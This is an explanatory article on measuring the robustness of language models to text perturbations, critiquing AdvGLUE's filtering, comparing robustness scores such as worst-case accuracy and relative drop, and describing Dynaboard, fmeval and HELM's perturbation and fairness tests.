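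That limit doesn't suit paraphrases, which may replace most of the words. For sentence-level attacks, Wang and colleagues used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words. They kept the highest-scoring items from each attack but did not give a cutoff.

Like TextFlint's automatic measures, neither check looks at the label.

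### Five workers for each item

Wang and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to check the labels. For each task, 100 workers first labelled 20 ordinary GLUE items and saw the correct answer after each one. Those who got at least 17 (85%) right went on to the label check. Seventy workers qualified for SST-2 and 33 for MNLI.

Five qualified workers then labelled each perturbed item, and Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four chose the original label. They did not require the text to read well, so "far smaller funny" could stay. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also separates validity from naturalness, counting an edited text as valid if people still give it the original label, whether or not they find it natural.

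The rule lets through some invalid items. If a review is so garbled that workers guess between "positive" and "negative", the chance that at least four of five pick the original label is 6 in 32, or about 19%. With MNLI's three labels, the chance is about 5%.

The filter also rejects some good items. When Wang and colleagues gave the qualified workers 100 unaltered items per task, the majority vote was wrong on 5 for SST-2 and 15 for MNLI. The filter would have discarded these items, along with any on which fewer than four workers agreed. Part of the human rejection rate therefore reflects hard tasks and tired workers rather than damage from the attacks.

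Filtering like this isn't very expensive. Workers earned $0.40 for a training batch on SST-2 and $1.00 on MNLI, and twice that in the main phase. If that was $0.80 and $2.00 per batch of ten items, five judgements cost about $0.40 per item on SST-2 and $1.00 on MNLI. Since workers rejected many items, each one that survived cost roughly $0.90 on SST-2 and $3.40 on MNLI.

### Success rates before and after filtering

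Wang and colleagues measured each attack with three numbers. Let *R* be the number of items that a surrogate gets right as written, *W* the number of those that it gets wrong after the attack, and *K* the number of those that also survive every filter. Then:

- attack success rate = *W* / *R*
- curated attack success rate = *K* / *R*
- filter rate = 1 − (curated success rate / success rate) = 1 − *K* / *W*

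(The formula in the paper puts the fraction inside the sum over items, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the surrogate was wrong to begin with. The ratio of counts must be what they meant.)

SememePSO, which swaps words using a dictionary of meanings, succeeded on 89.08% of SST-2 items before filtering. Its curated success rate, the rate after filtering, was 8.29%, which gives a filter rate of 1 − 8.29 / 89.08, or about 91%. No attack on any task had a curated success rate above 10.45%. The table gives averages over the eight attacks that went through the filters. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the workers agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

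| Task | Success rate | Curated success rate | Filter rate | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.48% | 6.47% | 85.82% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MNLI | 65.51% | 3.77% | 93.38% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| RTE | 71.39% | 6.85% | 87.07% | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| QNLI | 64.25% | 3.87% | 94.93% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| QQP | 42.28% | 1.99% | 96.11% | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The two lowest filter rates are low partly because of AdvFever, whose rewriting templates hardly ever fooled a model. It succeeded on only 0.57% of SST-2 items, about five sentences, but its 60% filter rate there counts as much in the average as the rates of attacks that produced hundreds of items. Dividing the average curated rate by the average success rate instead gives a filter rate of about 90% for both SST-2 and RTE.

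Agreement was bound to rise after filtering, because Wang and colleagues removed the items that workers disagreed about. They also report "human accuracy" of 85% to 92% on the filtered items, but they computed it by comparing one randomly chosen worker with the majority vote of the same five. When at least four of the five agree, that figure should fall between 80% and 100% however good the items are. The reported figures correspond to unanimous votes on about a quarter of the QNLI items and 60% of the RTE items. Only a new group of workers could show whether the labels are right.

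### What happened to 1,000 items

Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that only around 10% of the generated items got four matching votes for the original label. Workers judged only the items that had passed automatic checks, although the introduction reads as though they judged all of them. The appendix breaks down the filtering by stage for the five word-level attacks. Averaging over attacks and tasks gives the following path for 1,000 items that fooled the surrogate they were built against.

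| Check | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Must fool both other surrogates | 546 | 454 |
| Must change no more than 15% of words | 259 | 195 |
| At least four of five workers must agree | 77 | 118 |
| Their label must match the original | 46 | 72 |

Filtering for AdvGLUE removed about 93% of the items, in line with the paper's headline figure, but people rejected only 123 of the 1,000. According to the main text, automatic checks removed around 60% to 80%, while the appendix figures add up to between 77% and 85%, depending on the task.

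The 546 items that failed to transfer may still be valid. If "bybble" had fooled BERT but not RoBERTa, the review would still be positive and readable. The 259 items with too many changed words are more suspect, though three typos in an 18-word review would exceed the limit and probably wouldn't confuse readers.

Workers saw the remaining 195 items and rejected 63% of them, 39% for lack of agreement and 24% because they agreed on a different label. The rejection rate ranged from about 53% on SST-2 to 71% on MNLI. This is much better evidence of how often attacks produce invalid items, and the rate is still too high to trust an attack's output without checking it.

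This rate can't be applied directly to all 1,000 items, however, because broken items are more likely to pass the transfer check. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, all three surrogates should answer "negative", and all three are then counted as fooled because the recorded label is still "positive". An edit that preserves the meaning transfers only if the three surrogates share a weakness. So the items that failed to transfer were probably valid more often than the ones the workers saw, and the heavily edited items were probably valid less often. The data show only that somewhere between 12% and 93% of the 1,000 were invalid. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which as many as 34.5% of attack items had wrong labels, which is high but far below 90%.

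Attacks with similar filter rates can also differ widely in the quality of their output. On SST-2, the typo attack TextBugger has a filter rate of 90.04% and the synonym attack TextFooler 90.62%, but workers rejected only about 22% of the TextBugger items they saw, compared with 63% for TextFooler. Most of TextBugger's losses came from the transfer and word-count checks. The workers' rejections are therefore more useful for choosing between the two.

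Wang and colleagues could have measured validity by sending workers a random sample of about 200 items before running any automatic checks. Running the checks first was sensible for building a benchmark, since it saved paying workers to review about 800 of every 1,000 items, but it meant they could not tell how many of those 800 were valid.

Other work does support their broader warning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) found that four widely used word-substitution methods produce a large fraction of invalid replacements. It also found the usual automatic checks on meaning and grammar "highly insufficient" for catching them, which fits the 63% that AdvGLUE's workers rejected after automatic checks.

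### Labels that slipped through

At least one example in the paper has the wrong label. The QQP questions "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" were originally labeled "not equivalent". A syntactic attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, but the label is still "not equivalent", so a model that correctly answers "equivalent" is marked wrong. Under the filtering rule, at least four of the five workers must have missed the change from 26 to 24, which a similarity score can also easily miss.

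Another QQP item is at best doubtful. SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers have "influenced your life the most", and the changed question is still labeled equivalent to one about who has had the greatest influence on your life. Most readers would guess what the writer meant, but the surrogates' answer, "not equivalent", is easy to defend.

Two examples from the handful in the paper are too few to show how common such errors are. Finding out would require relabeling a proper sample, which outsiders can do only for the 738 development items, since Wang and colleagues keep the test items private and score submitted models on a server. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues propose a measure that would help. It compares how well people and models do on a dataset, because people should get an adversarial item right and models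 should get it wrong. It also flags poor items.

### Items chosen because BERT and RoBERTa fail them

Human filtering can fix labels, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing items a particular model got wrong. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 200 of 1,000 perturbed reviews, with 100 failures in common. If a tester keeps only the 200 reviews the first model got wrong, that model scores 0% and the other scores 50%.

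Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing new copies of BERT and RoBERTa, trained from different random starting points than the surrogates. Copies of a model still share many of its mistakes, however. The new BERT scored 33.03% on SST-2, which has two possible answers. A model that the edits merely confused would score near 50%, so the lower score suggests that the benchmark collects BERT's particular errors.

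Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, which removes test items that are easy for a chosen model, the adversary, without changing the text of the rest. Each model served as the adversary in turn, and the group then tested all 18 on the remaining items. Apart from the weakest, which could not fall further, almost every model dropped several places in the ranking on the set that its own base model had filtered, and none rose. The other models' ranks also changed depending on the adversary.

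The filtered sets were harder for every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The surviving items were also the ones the original annotators had disagreed about most, so comparisons between models depended on the most contentious labels. AdvGLUE's four-vote rule guards against this, but if the candidates lean towards doubtful items, more of those will pass the workers' checks by luck.

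AFLite differs enough from AdvGLUE's method that the size of the effect may not carry over. Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, which supplies 193 of AdvGLUE's test items. ANLI's writers made up inference items until a particular model failed. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the last two rounds, scored well below chance on items from those rounds, while most other models scored at chance.

Wang and colleagues considered the objection that a model could top their leaderboard just by making different mistakes from the surrogates. They reply that the items must expose shared weaknesses, because ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, averaged 41.69 on AdvGLUE against RoBERTa's 50.21. This gap shows that being a surrogate isn't the only thing that affects scores. But ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE, and it matched or beat RoBERTa on the other three tasks. One model's low scores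 on two tasks can't rule out a bias against the surrogates, and the surrogates weren't very varied, since two of the three were versions of RoBERTa.

### DeBERTa's 60.86, and the items nobody filtered

DeBERTa did best of the models Wang and colleagues tested, averaging 92.67 on the ordinary GLUE items and 60.86 on AdvGLUE, a gap of 31.81 points. The AdvGLUE score comes from items that other models had already failed, so the gap doesn't mean that typos and synonyms would make DeBERTa misclassify a third of ordinary reviews.

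The average also combines filtered and unfiltered items. Wang and colleagues did not filter the distraction and human-crafted items, which make up 35% of the test set, because they considered them valid by construction or already checked by their original makers. They sampled enough of these items from each method to match the filtered attacks. The AdvGLUE home page still describes every item as "highly agreed among human annotators", but AdvGLUE's own workers could not have established this for the unfiltered items.

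The unfiltered items account for much of the gap. DeBERTa scored 74.87% on typos but 47.22% on distractions and 22.80% on the ANLI items. The human-crafted items also have no GLUE original, so testers cannot compare a model's answers before and after an edit. For these items, the fall from 92.67 partly reflects harder questions. A tester who wants the effect of perturbation alone should leave out the human-crafted items and report the filtered attacks separately.

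### Filtering in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks use language models for much of the checking that AdvGLUE's workers did. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of text. Its attacks on a model called Jev produced 10,093 candidate edits. Two outside language models then answered each edited item without being given the recorded answer, and an edit counted as valid only if both gave that answer. Jev answered wrongly after at least one edit on 69.7% of the items it had originally got right, or 36.6% when only valid edits were counted.

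This check came before any selection for transfer, so the drop from 69.7% to 36.6% reflects only label problems, unlike AdvGLUE's filter rate. However, the check is probably too strict, because it rejects valid edits that fool both Jev and the two checking models. The true rate may therefore lie between the two figures.

Lan and colleagues then favored edits that fooled more models in a set of six and used GPT-5 to compare each version's meaning with the original. People made the final decision on every text edit, leaving 141 text perturbations. To address the bias that Phang and colleagues describe, Lan and colleagues also tested 24 models that were not used in the selection. All 24 made errors, though the most resistant failed on only 11.4% of the edits. Scores for held-out models like these are the appropriate ones to compare.

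*TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, had ten experts vote on the candidates as a final check and kept those that at least 90% of the votes judged valid. About 86% passed, a far higher rate than AdvGLUE's, but a model had already screened these candidates. The experts also read the whole history of how each item was made, including the models' responses, which could easily sway them. AdvGLUE's workers had to supply a label themselves, so an item was less likely to pass by accident.

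Agreement between annotators can be hard to interpret when they accept most items. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026), five annotators reviewed 640 distorted tables and accepted 506. On a shared sample they gave the same verdict 83% of the time, but their kappa was 0.11. When annotators mark nearly every item valid, two of them will agree about 81% of the time by chance, and kappa measures only the agreement beyond that. The researchers reported a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance and was 0.79. The same problem could lower kappa for other imbalanced labels, so raw agreement should always appear beside it.

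Edits that don't search for a model's weak points need much less filtering. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, deleted small words, and split and merged words in six question sets. GPT-5 checked 2,400 of the edited questions and found only five in which the edit had removed or changed something needed for the answer. In one kind of failure, the edit damaged a "greater than", which can change the logic of a question.

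The judge probably passed too many items. Romanou and colleagues had three experts check a smaller sample, and the experts agreed with each other 89% of the time. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no question, then in 11% of comparisons one expert flagged an item that the other passed. The experts must therefore have flagged at least 5% of items on average, while the judge flagged 0.2%. Even 5% is far below the 63% that AdvGLUE's workers rejected.

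*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports the same contrast in coding tasks, based on reading a sample from 38,692 perturbed items. Edits from ReCode, a collection of 28 perturbations, generally kept the meaning, while attacks from the OpenAttack toolkit sometimes damaged it, especially when they replaced synonyms or characters. Changing the meaning is one of the easiest ways for an attack to change a model's answer. Testers can therefore check random typos by reading a sample, but they should have people label every item an attack produces.

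## Scoring answers to perturbed items

Even with valid perturbed items, the choice of score can determine which of two models looks more robust. Four scores are in common use, and they can lead to different conclusions from plain accuracy on the same answers.

### Four formulas and two models

Suppose a tester makes several perturbed versions of every item. Let *orig* be a model's accuracy on the original items and *pert* its accuracy on the perturbed ones, averaged over the versions. Then:

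- accuracy drop = *orig* − *pert*
- relative drop = 1 − *pert* / *orig*
- unchanged predictions = the share of perturbed copies that get the same answer as their original
- worst-case accuracy = the share of items that the model answers correctly in every version, including the original

The relative drop comes from the PromptBench study, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) later renamed *PromptRobust*. They call this measure the performance drop rate and chose it because their tasks use different scales. Flan-T5-large, a Google model, scored 0.95 for accuracy on film reviews and 0.18 on a set of translations. A fall of 0.05 would be minor for the reviews but would be more than a quarter of the translation score.

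Dynaboard, a service for comparing models, scored models on how often their predictions stayed the same after perturbation. HELM uses worst-case accuracy across all versions of an item, always including the original, so this score can't be higher than the model's ordinary accuracy.

An example with 10 items, each perturbed in three ways (a typo, lower case and an extra sentence), shows how the scores differ. Model A gets 9 of the originals right. In each perturbed version it misses the same item plus one more, which is different each time. Model B gets the same 7 items right in all four versions and gives the same wrong answers to the other 3.

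| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals | 90% | 70% |
| Mean accuracy on the perturbed versions | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 0 points |
| Relative drop | 11% | 0% |
| Unchanged predictions | 90% | 100% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 60% | 70% |

Model A is right more often with or without the perturbations, but B has better scores on all four robustness metrics. If customers each send one message, typos included, A is the better choice because it gets 80% of them right. B may be better for a spam filter, because spammers can keep rewording a message until it gets through. They would eventually get past A on 4 of the 10 items and B on 3, though B misses those 3 even without rewording.

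A tester should therefore publish both accuracies next to whichever robustness score they choose. Readers can calculate the accuracy drop and the relative drop from the two accuracies, but not the other two scores, which depend on the individual answers.

### More versions, lower worst-case accuracy

If a model has a 5% chance of failing each version of an item, independently of the others, its mean accuracy is 95% however many versions there are. Its worst-case accuracy falls from 95% with one version to 86% with three, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty.

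In practice, failures are correlated across versions of an item, since a confusing review is likely to cause errors in several of them. If the same 5% of items fail in every version, worst-case accuracy stays at 95% however many versions there are. Most models will fall between this case and full independence, and a tester has to look at the answers to see where.

Worst-case scores from suites with different numbers of versions therefore can't be compared directly. The same model, with the same weakness, could score 86% on one suite and 60% on another. If the answers to each version are available, though, the tester can adjust for the difference. To estimate what a ten-version suite would have shown with only three versions, the tester calculates the chance, for each item, that three versions drawn at random were all answered correctly, then averages these chances over all items. For an item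 that the model got right in nine of ten versions, the chance is 70%, because the failed version has a 30% chance of being among the three.

### Dynaboard and the model that never changes its mind

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built Dynaboard because leaderboards mostly ranked models by accuracy and relied on scores that developers reported themselves. Developers uploaded their models to Dynaboard, which ran them all on the same data and hardware. It covered natural language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

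Dynaboard measured robustness with seven TextFlint transformations: contractions, keyboard slips, scanning errors, punctuation changes, misspellings, typos and changes of letter case. The score was the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. Like CheckList's invariance tests, this method needs no labels, so a tester can use it on real customer messages.

It also shares their weakness, because a model that never changes its answer passes. Ma and colleagues included very simple programs as baselines, and on inference, one that always answers "neutral" scored 100 for robustness. DeBERTa, the most accurate model, scored 75.70. In question answering, a program that returns the whole passage as its answer scored 91.61, almost the same as the best real model, ELECTRA-large, at 91.64. The program's F1 was 5.99, compared with 76.07 for ELECTRA-large.

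This also affected the overall ranking. Dynaboard combines its measurements into a "Dynascore", which by default gives half the weight to accuracy (or F1) and splits the rest equally between speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Before combining them, Dynaboard converts each measurement into points of accuracy, using the average trade-off between adjacent models in the accuracy ranking. On sentiment, a program that always gives the same answer had a Dynascore of 57.94, higher than the 57.39 of FastText, a simple but real classifier, even though the program's F1 was 35.93 and FastText's was 53.32.

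Recalculating the scores from the published figures shows why. FastText gains about 8.7 points from its better F1, while the constant program gains about 3.9 from robustness and 5.0 from fairness. Dynaboard also measured fairness by checking whether predictions changed, in that case after swapping names and gendered words. Ma and colleagues gave accuracy half the weight to avoid favouring such programs, but here that wasn't quite enough. Users could change the weights.

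When labels exist, an easy solution is to count an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the perturbation. With one perturbed version per item, this score is worst-case accuracy.

### Relative drops when the model was barely working

Relative drops mislead when the original accuracy is close to what guessing would give. On a task with two equally common labels, guessing gets 50%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% has a relative drop of 22%. Another that falls from 55% to 50% has a relative drop of only 9%, although it now does no better than guessing. Subtracting 50 points from each accuracy before computing the relative drop gives 50% for the first model and 100% for the second.

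Very low accuracies cause the opposite problem, because they make the ratio unstable. Suppose nine perturbed instructions each halve a model's accuracy and a tenth raises it from 5% to 60%. The tenth has a relative drop of −1,100%, so the average over all ten is −65%, which wrongly suggests that perturbing the instructions usually helps.

In PromptRobust, Vicuna, an open model from 2023, got 12.90% of three-way inference pairs right with unaltered instructions, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Many of its replies probably contained no usable label. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna instructions perturbed to fool T5, its average performance drop rate was −1.39 (standard deviation 5.67). Taken literally, the perturbed instructions more than doubled its accuracy on average. I would conclude only that the baseline was too low to divide by.

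Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine learning developers, leaves the performance drop rate out of its Weave library because the rate is asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% change, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 counts as 100%. The rate can also be negative, and it is undefined when the original score is zero. Cerebras-GPT-13B, for example, got 0.00% of duplicate-question pairs right before any perturbation, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of the attacks.

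The simplest precaution is to set a minimum accuracy on the unperturbed items, well above chance, and to report no relative drop for models below it.

### How fmeval scores a change

*Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes Amazon's open-source library. The library's robustness test can introduce keyboard typos (ButterFingers), change random letters to upper case, or add or remove spaces at random. All three perturbations are adapted from NL-Augmenter.

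The tester picks one kind of perturbation, and fmeval generates several perturbed versions of each item. If the model scores *s* on the original item and *s*ⱼ on version *j*, the item's result is the average of |*s* − *s*ⱼ| over the versions. Because the differences are absolute, an answer that improves adds as much as one that gets worse. If typos change 10 answers in 100 from right to wrong and 10 others from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, but fmeval reports a change of 20 points.

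In the paper's sample report, one model's exact-match score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 0, and its change after perturbation was 0.004. A score of 0 can't fall, so every change that fmeval recorded there was an answer that became correct, and the 0.004 is a gain in accuracy rather than a loss.

The size of the change also depends on the model's original accuracy. In a case study, Schwöbel and colleagues compared seven models on question answering, and the more accurate models generally had larger changes. A model that gets almost nothing right can't score much lower. The group therefore also divided each change by the original score, and by that measure one of the most accurate models was the most robust. However, this division brings back the problem with low baselines.

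For classification, fmeval searches the model's reply for a valid label. "The answer is 3" counts as 3, but "negative" doesn't count as 0 even if 0 is the code for a negative review. A typo in the input that makes the model write "negative" instead of "0" therefore looks like a failure of understanding. Testers can replace the search function, and reading some of the replies it couldn't match helps them judge whether a drop in score is real.

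### Free text

For summarization, fmeval scores the summaries of the original and perturbed articles against the same reference summary and takes the difference between the two scores. Open-ended generation has no reference, because a prompt such as the first few words of a Wikipedia sentence has many acceptable continuations.

Here fmeval compares the two outputs with each other using word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the text. "This is a cat" and "this is a dog" differ in one word of four, so the rate is 0.25.

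Word error rate doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed. If a model writes "The capital is Paris" for the original prompt and "Paris is the capital" after a typo is added, the rate is 1.0. If it instead writes "The capital is Lyon" after the typo, which is wrong, the rate is only 0.25.

LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, instead reports the proportion of perturbed responses that are semantically equivalent. This allows for differences in word order, but a person or program has to judge equivalence. Like Dynaboard's score, it also doesn't measure correctness, so a chatbot that answers "Lyon" every time gets a perfect score even if the answer is wrong.

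According to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's Bedrock service still uses word error rate to score robustness in general text generation, with five kinds of perturbation: fmeval's three, plus conversion to lower case and writing numbers as words. The SageMaker evaluations that gave fmeval a point-and-click interface have closed to new customers, according to a personal blog, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*.

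### Repeating the original items

A fine-tuned classifier such as BERT normally gives the same answer to the same text, so users of the early suites could attribute any change in its answer to the perturbation. Current language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers. Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduces this variation but often doesn't eliminate it for models behind an API.

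The fmeval sample report may show this as well. It gives the same model an F1 of 0.092 on BoolQ in the accuracy section and 0.075 in the robustness section, apparently both for unperturbed questions. Either the model answered differently the second time or the two tests used different questions. If the model answered differently, asking again changed the score by at least 0.018 per question on average, compared with 0.096 after perturbation. The formula in the paper does not correct for this, so any such variation counts as an effect of the typos.

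A noise baseline measures how many answers change without any perturbation. It comes from running the original items again and scoring the repeat as though it were a perturbed version. If 24 of a model's 200 answers change when a typo is added (88% unchanged) and 14 change on a plain repeat (93% unchanged), only about 10 of the 24 changes, or 5 percentage points, can be attributed to the typo. This figure is rough because some answers might have changed for either reason.

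The baseline matters more for some scores than for others. Random changes in an answer go both ways, so in an accuracy drop they tend to cancel out and only add scatter. They never cancel out in unchanged predictions, fmeval's absolute change or worst-case accuracy, where they can only make the model look worse. If the earlier model with a 5% chance of failing each version fails just as often on identical copies, its worst-case accuracy over ten versions is about 60% even though the perturbations did nothing. The tester would find this out by running the unaltered items ten times, which would also give a worst-case accuracy of about 60%. The number of repeats has to match the number of versions for this comparison to work.

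Model A might be an example of this. If it also misses a different extra item each time it repeats the unaltered test, its worst-case accuracy of 60% comes from general unreliability. That is still worth knowing, but correcting customers' spelling would not help.

Testers should also avoid perturbing only the items that the model got right on its first run. Suppose a model always answers 80 out of 100 items correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. It will get about 90 right on the first run and miss about 5 of those 90 on an identical second run. A tester who had added typos between the runs would blame the typos for those misses. Attack success rate, which counts only items that were right as written, has a worse version of this problem, because an attack that tries ten edits on each item has ten chances to hit a wrong answer.

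Even with a baseline, an accuracy drop on a small test can be due to chance. If a typo turns 16 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right among 200 reviews, accuracy drops by 4 points. If the typo had no real effect, each of the 24 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time. With 400 reviews and a split of 32 to 16, accuracy would also drop by 4 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

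## Perturbing a broad set of benchmarks: HELM

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) includes robustness in its standard evaluation, whereas toolkits and fixed benchmarks measure it only when a tester chooses to use them. In 2022, a group at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tasks and reported each model's robustness and fairness scores alongside its accuracy.

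### Why robustness became a standard score

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that most benchmarks put accuracy first and left everything else to specialist datasets. A tester who measures accuracy on exam questions and robustness on film reviews cannot tell whether the more accurate model is also more fragile. HELM therefore measures up to seven qualities on each task: accuracy, robustness, fairness, social bias, toxicity, efficiency and calibration (whether a model that is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time).

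The group chose the seven qualities by listing those studied at AI conferences and keeping the ones a tester can measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Under this rule, transformations were also the practical kind of robustness test, because attacks were too expensive to run on 30 models and subpopulation tests need labelled subgroups and some knowledge of the training data.

Ma and colleagues had published robustness scores in Dynaboard a year earlier. HELM covers many more tasks and uses worst-case accuracy instead of Dynaboard's share of predictions that perturbation leaves unchanged.

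### Fourteen of the sixteen core scenarios

HELM calls a combination of task, subject area and language a scenario. It has 16 core scenarios, all in English, and 14 of them received both robustness and fairness perturbations:

- nine question-answering sets, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a text) and NarrativeQA (questions about stories)
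- two versions of a search task in which the model ranks passages for a query
- IMDB film reviews, for sentiment
- CivilComments, for spotting toxic comments
- RAFT, a bundle of 11 small classification tasks.

The other two are the summarization sets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. Liang and colleagues left them out because they could not say in general how the reference answer should change when the input does. If an article contains "recieve", it is unclear whether a good summary should correct it. If the code rewrites an article in African American English, the summary might reasonably be in that dialect or the original one. Liang and colleagues ask which dialect a model should reply in but do not settle the question. The fmeval library keeps the original reference.

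### One sentence through the robustness recipe

The robustness test makes four edits in a fixed order. The last row of the table shows each space as a dot.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | It is a charming film and the director should receive an award in Berlin. |
| Put everything in lower case | it is a charming film and the director should receive an award in berlin. |
| Contract phrases on a fixed list | it's a charming film and the director should receive an award in berlin. |
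| Try to misspell each word, with a 10% chance | it's a charming film and the director should recieve an award in berlin. |
| Replace each space with one to three spaces | it's··a·charming···film·and··the·director···should··recieve·an··award···in·berlin. |

The misspellings come from Wikipedia's list of common ones. One NL-Augmenter transformation uses this list to correct spelling, and HELM uses it in reverse to introduce errors. Many words have no entry, so the sentence's 13 words would get fewer than 1.3 misspellings on average. The random spacing changes practically every item, so there is no need to divide a drop in the robustness score by a transformation rate.

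Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, the documentation for the code, calls this combination MildMix and gives the same settings except for the last step, which it describes as replacing a space with zero to three spaces, "thus potentially merging words". If all four counts were equally likely, about three of the sentence's 12 gaps would disappear, producing strings like "thedirector". That would be a much harsher test than the paper's. Anyone reusing MildMix can check which description is right by printing a few dozen items.

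HELM makes one copy of each item with all four edits. As with TextFlint's combined edits, this means a tester can't trace a failure to one edit. Making four copies with one edit each would be more informative, but it would add to the cost of an evaluation that already took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

Liang and colleagues used only natural, fairly mild edits. HELM's code library also contains rougher ones, which might have been a poor choice. For example, the documentation shows the synonym swap turning "This was a good movie, would watch again" into "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". The library's keyboard typos are adapted from NL-Augmenter's ButterFingers, but HELM's version no longer allows a letter to replace itself, so the same setting will produce more typos.

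Even mild edits can occasionally damage an item. For example, lowercasing turns "the US" into "the us" and "WHO guidelines" into "who guidelines". This is probably rare in film reviews and more common in exam questions.

### Contrast sets: edits that should change the answer

MildMix contains only edits that preserve the label. Liang and colleagues also wanted to test edits that change it, but they knew of no general program that could alter a text's meaning and work out the new answer. They instead used contrast sets, for which a dataset's creators edit its items by hand, making small changes that alter the correct answer.

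Contrast sets existed for only two of the 16 core scenarios, BoolQ and IMDB. HELM drops the BoolQ edits that don't change the answer. In the documentation's IMDB example, a negative film review says that all of the director Park's effort adds up "to so very little". The edited version says the effort comes "to fruition", calls the gags hilarious instead of copious, and is labeled positive.

The documentation's BoolQ example is less convincing. The passage describes *The Fate of the Furious* and mentions plans for the ninth and tenth films in the series. The original question asks whether this is the last movie, and the answer is no. The edited question asks whether it is "the first of multiple movies", and the recorded answer is "yes". The film is the eighth in the series, so "yes" is correct only if the question means the first of the films still to come. A careful model could answer "no"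 and be marked wrong.

The contrast sets lowered scores much more than MildMix did. On IMDB, MildMix lowered the score of GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, by 1.7 points, while the contrast sets lowered it from 95.6% to 86.9%. Liang and colleagues conclude that automatic edits may understate how fragile models are. That seems fair for GLM, since it clearly could do the task.

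Some weaker models did far worse. GPT-J got 55% of the BoolQ questions right, but only 3.6% when it had to get the edited versions right as well. Babbage, a small OpenAI model, went from 52% to 8.6% on IMDB. GPT-J and babbage were probably giving nearly the same answer to every item. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a program that always gives the same one gets about half of a balanced set right. It scores zero on the contrast sets because it never gets both an item and its reversed copy right. The two models' plain accuracy, close to 50%, already suggested that they could not do the tasks.

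### Swapping words that mark a group

HELM's fairness test asks whether a model does equally well when the text comes from, or mentions, a different group of people. Most datasets do not record who wrote each text or whom it is about. The group therefore made its own comparison by changing words in the existing items. The appendix describes five swaps:

- Standard American English words become African American English ones, using a published word list.
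- Pronouns change between "he", "she" and gender-neutral forms.
- Gendered nouns change, such as "grandfather" to "grandmother".
- First names typical of one race or gender become names typical of another.
- Surnames change in the same way, by race.

The code makes every swap it can instead of a random selection. It also edits the recorded answer, so if "he" becomes "she" in the question, the same change is made in the answer.

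Liang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They do not consider the word substitutions "a strong simulation" of African American English, and the substitutions also leave out its grammar. The pronoun code does not track which person each pronoun refers to. Their lists of typical names rest on associations that shift over time, and surnames change through marriage. Every perturbed item still starts from one group's text, so the test misses differences in what groups write about and how. They nevertheless expected the swaps to overestimate gaps between groups, because the code replaces every word it can, and they preferred overestimating the gaps to underestimating them.

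For dialect, however, later evidence suggests that automatic perturbations understate how much scores drop. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) used the grammar rules from *Multi-VALUE* (2022) to add African American English features to reasoning problems. The scores of five models, including GPT-4o, generally fell further as the rules added more features. Even at the highest setting, the drops were mostly far smaller than those on prompts that people had rewritten in the dialect. Only the smallest model, Phi-3-Mini, had a larger drop with the rules. HELM changes only words, so its dialect test probably understates the drop too, at least on reasoning tasks.

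HELM also directly measures how well models predict real tweets, using the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (fewer is better). Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT needed 1.506 bits per byte for tweets in White-aligned English and 2.114 for those in African American English, about 40% more. Every model did worse on the African American English tweets. Some of that gap could come from differences in topic or spelling, but the word swaps would not show any of it.

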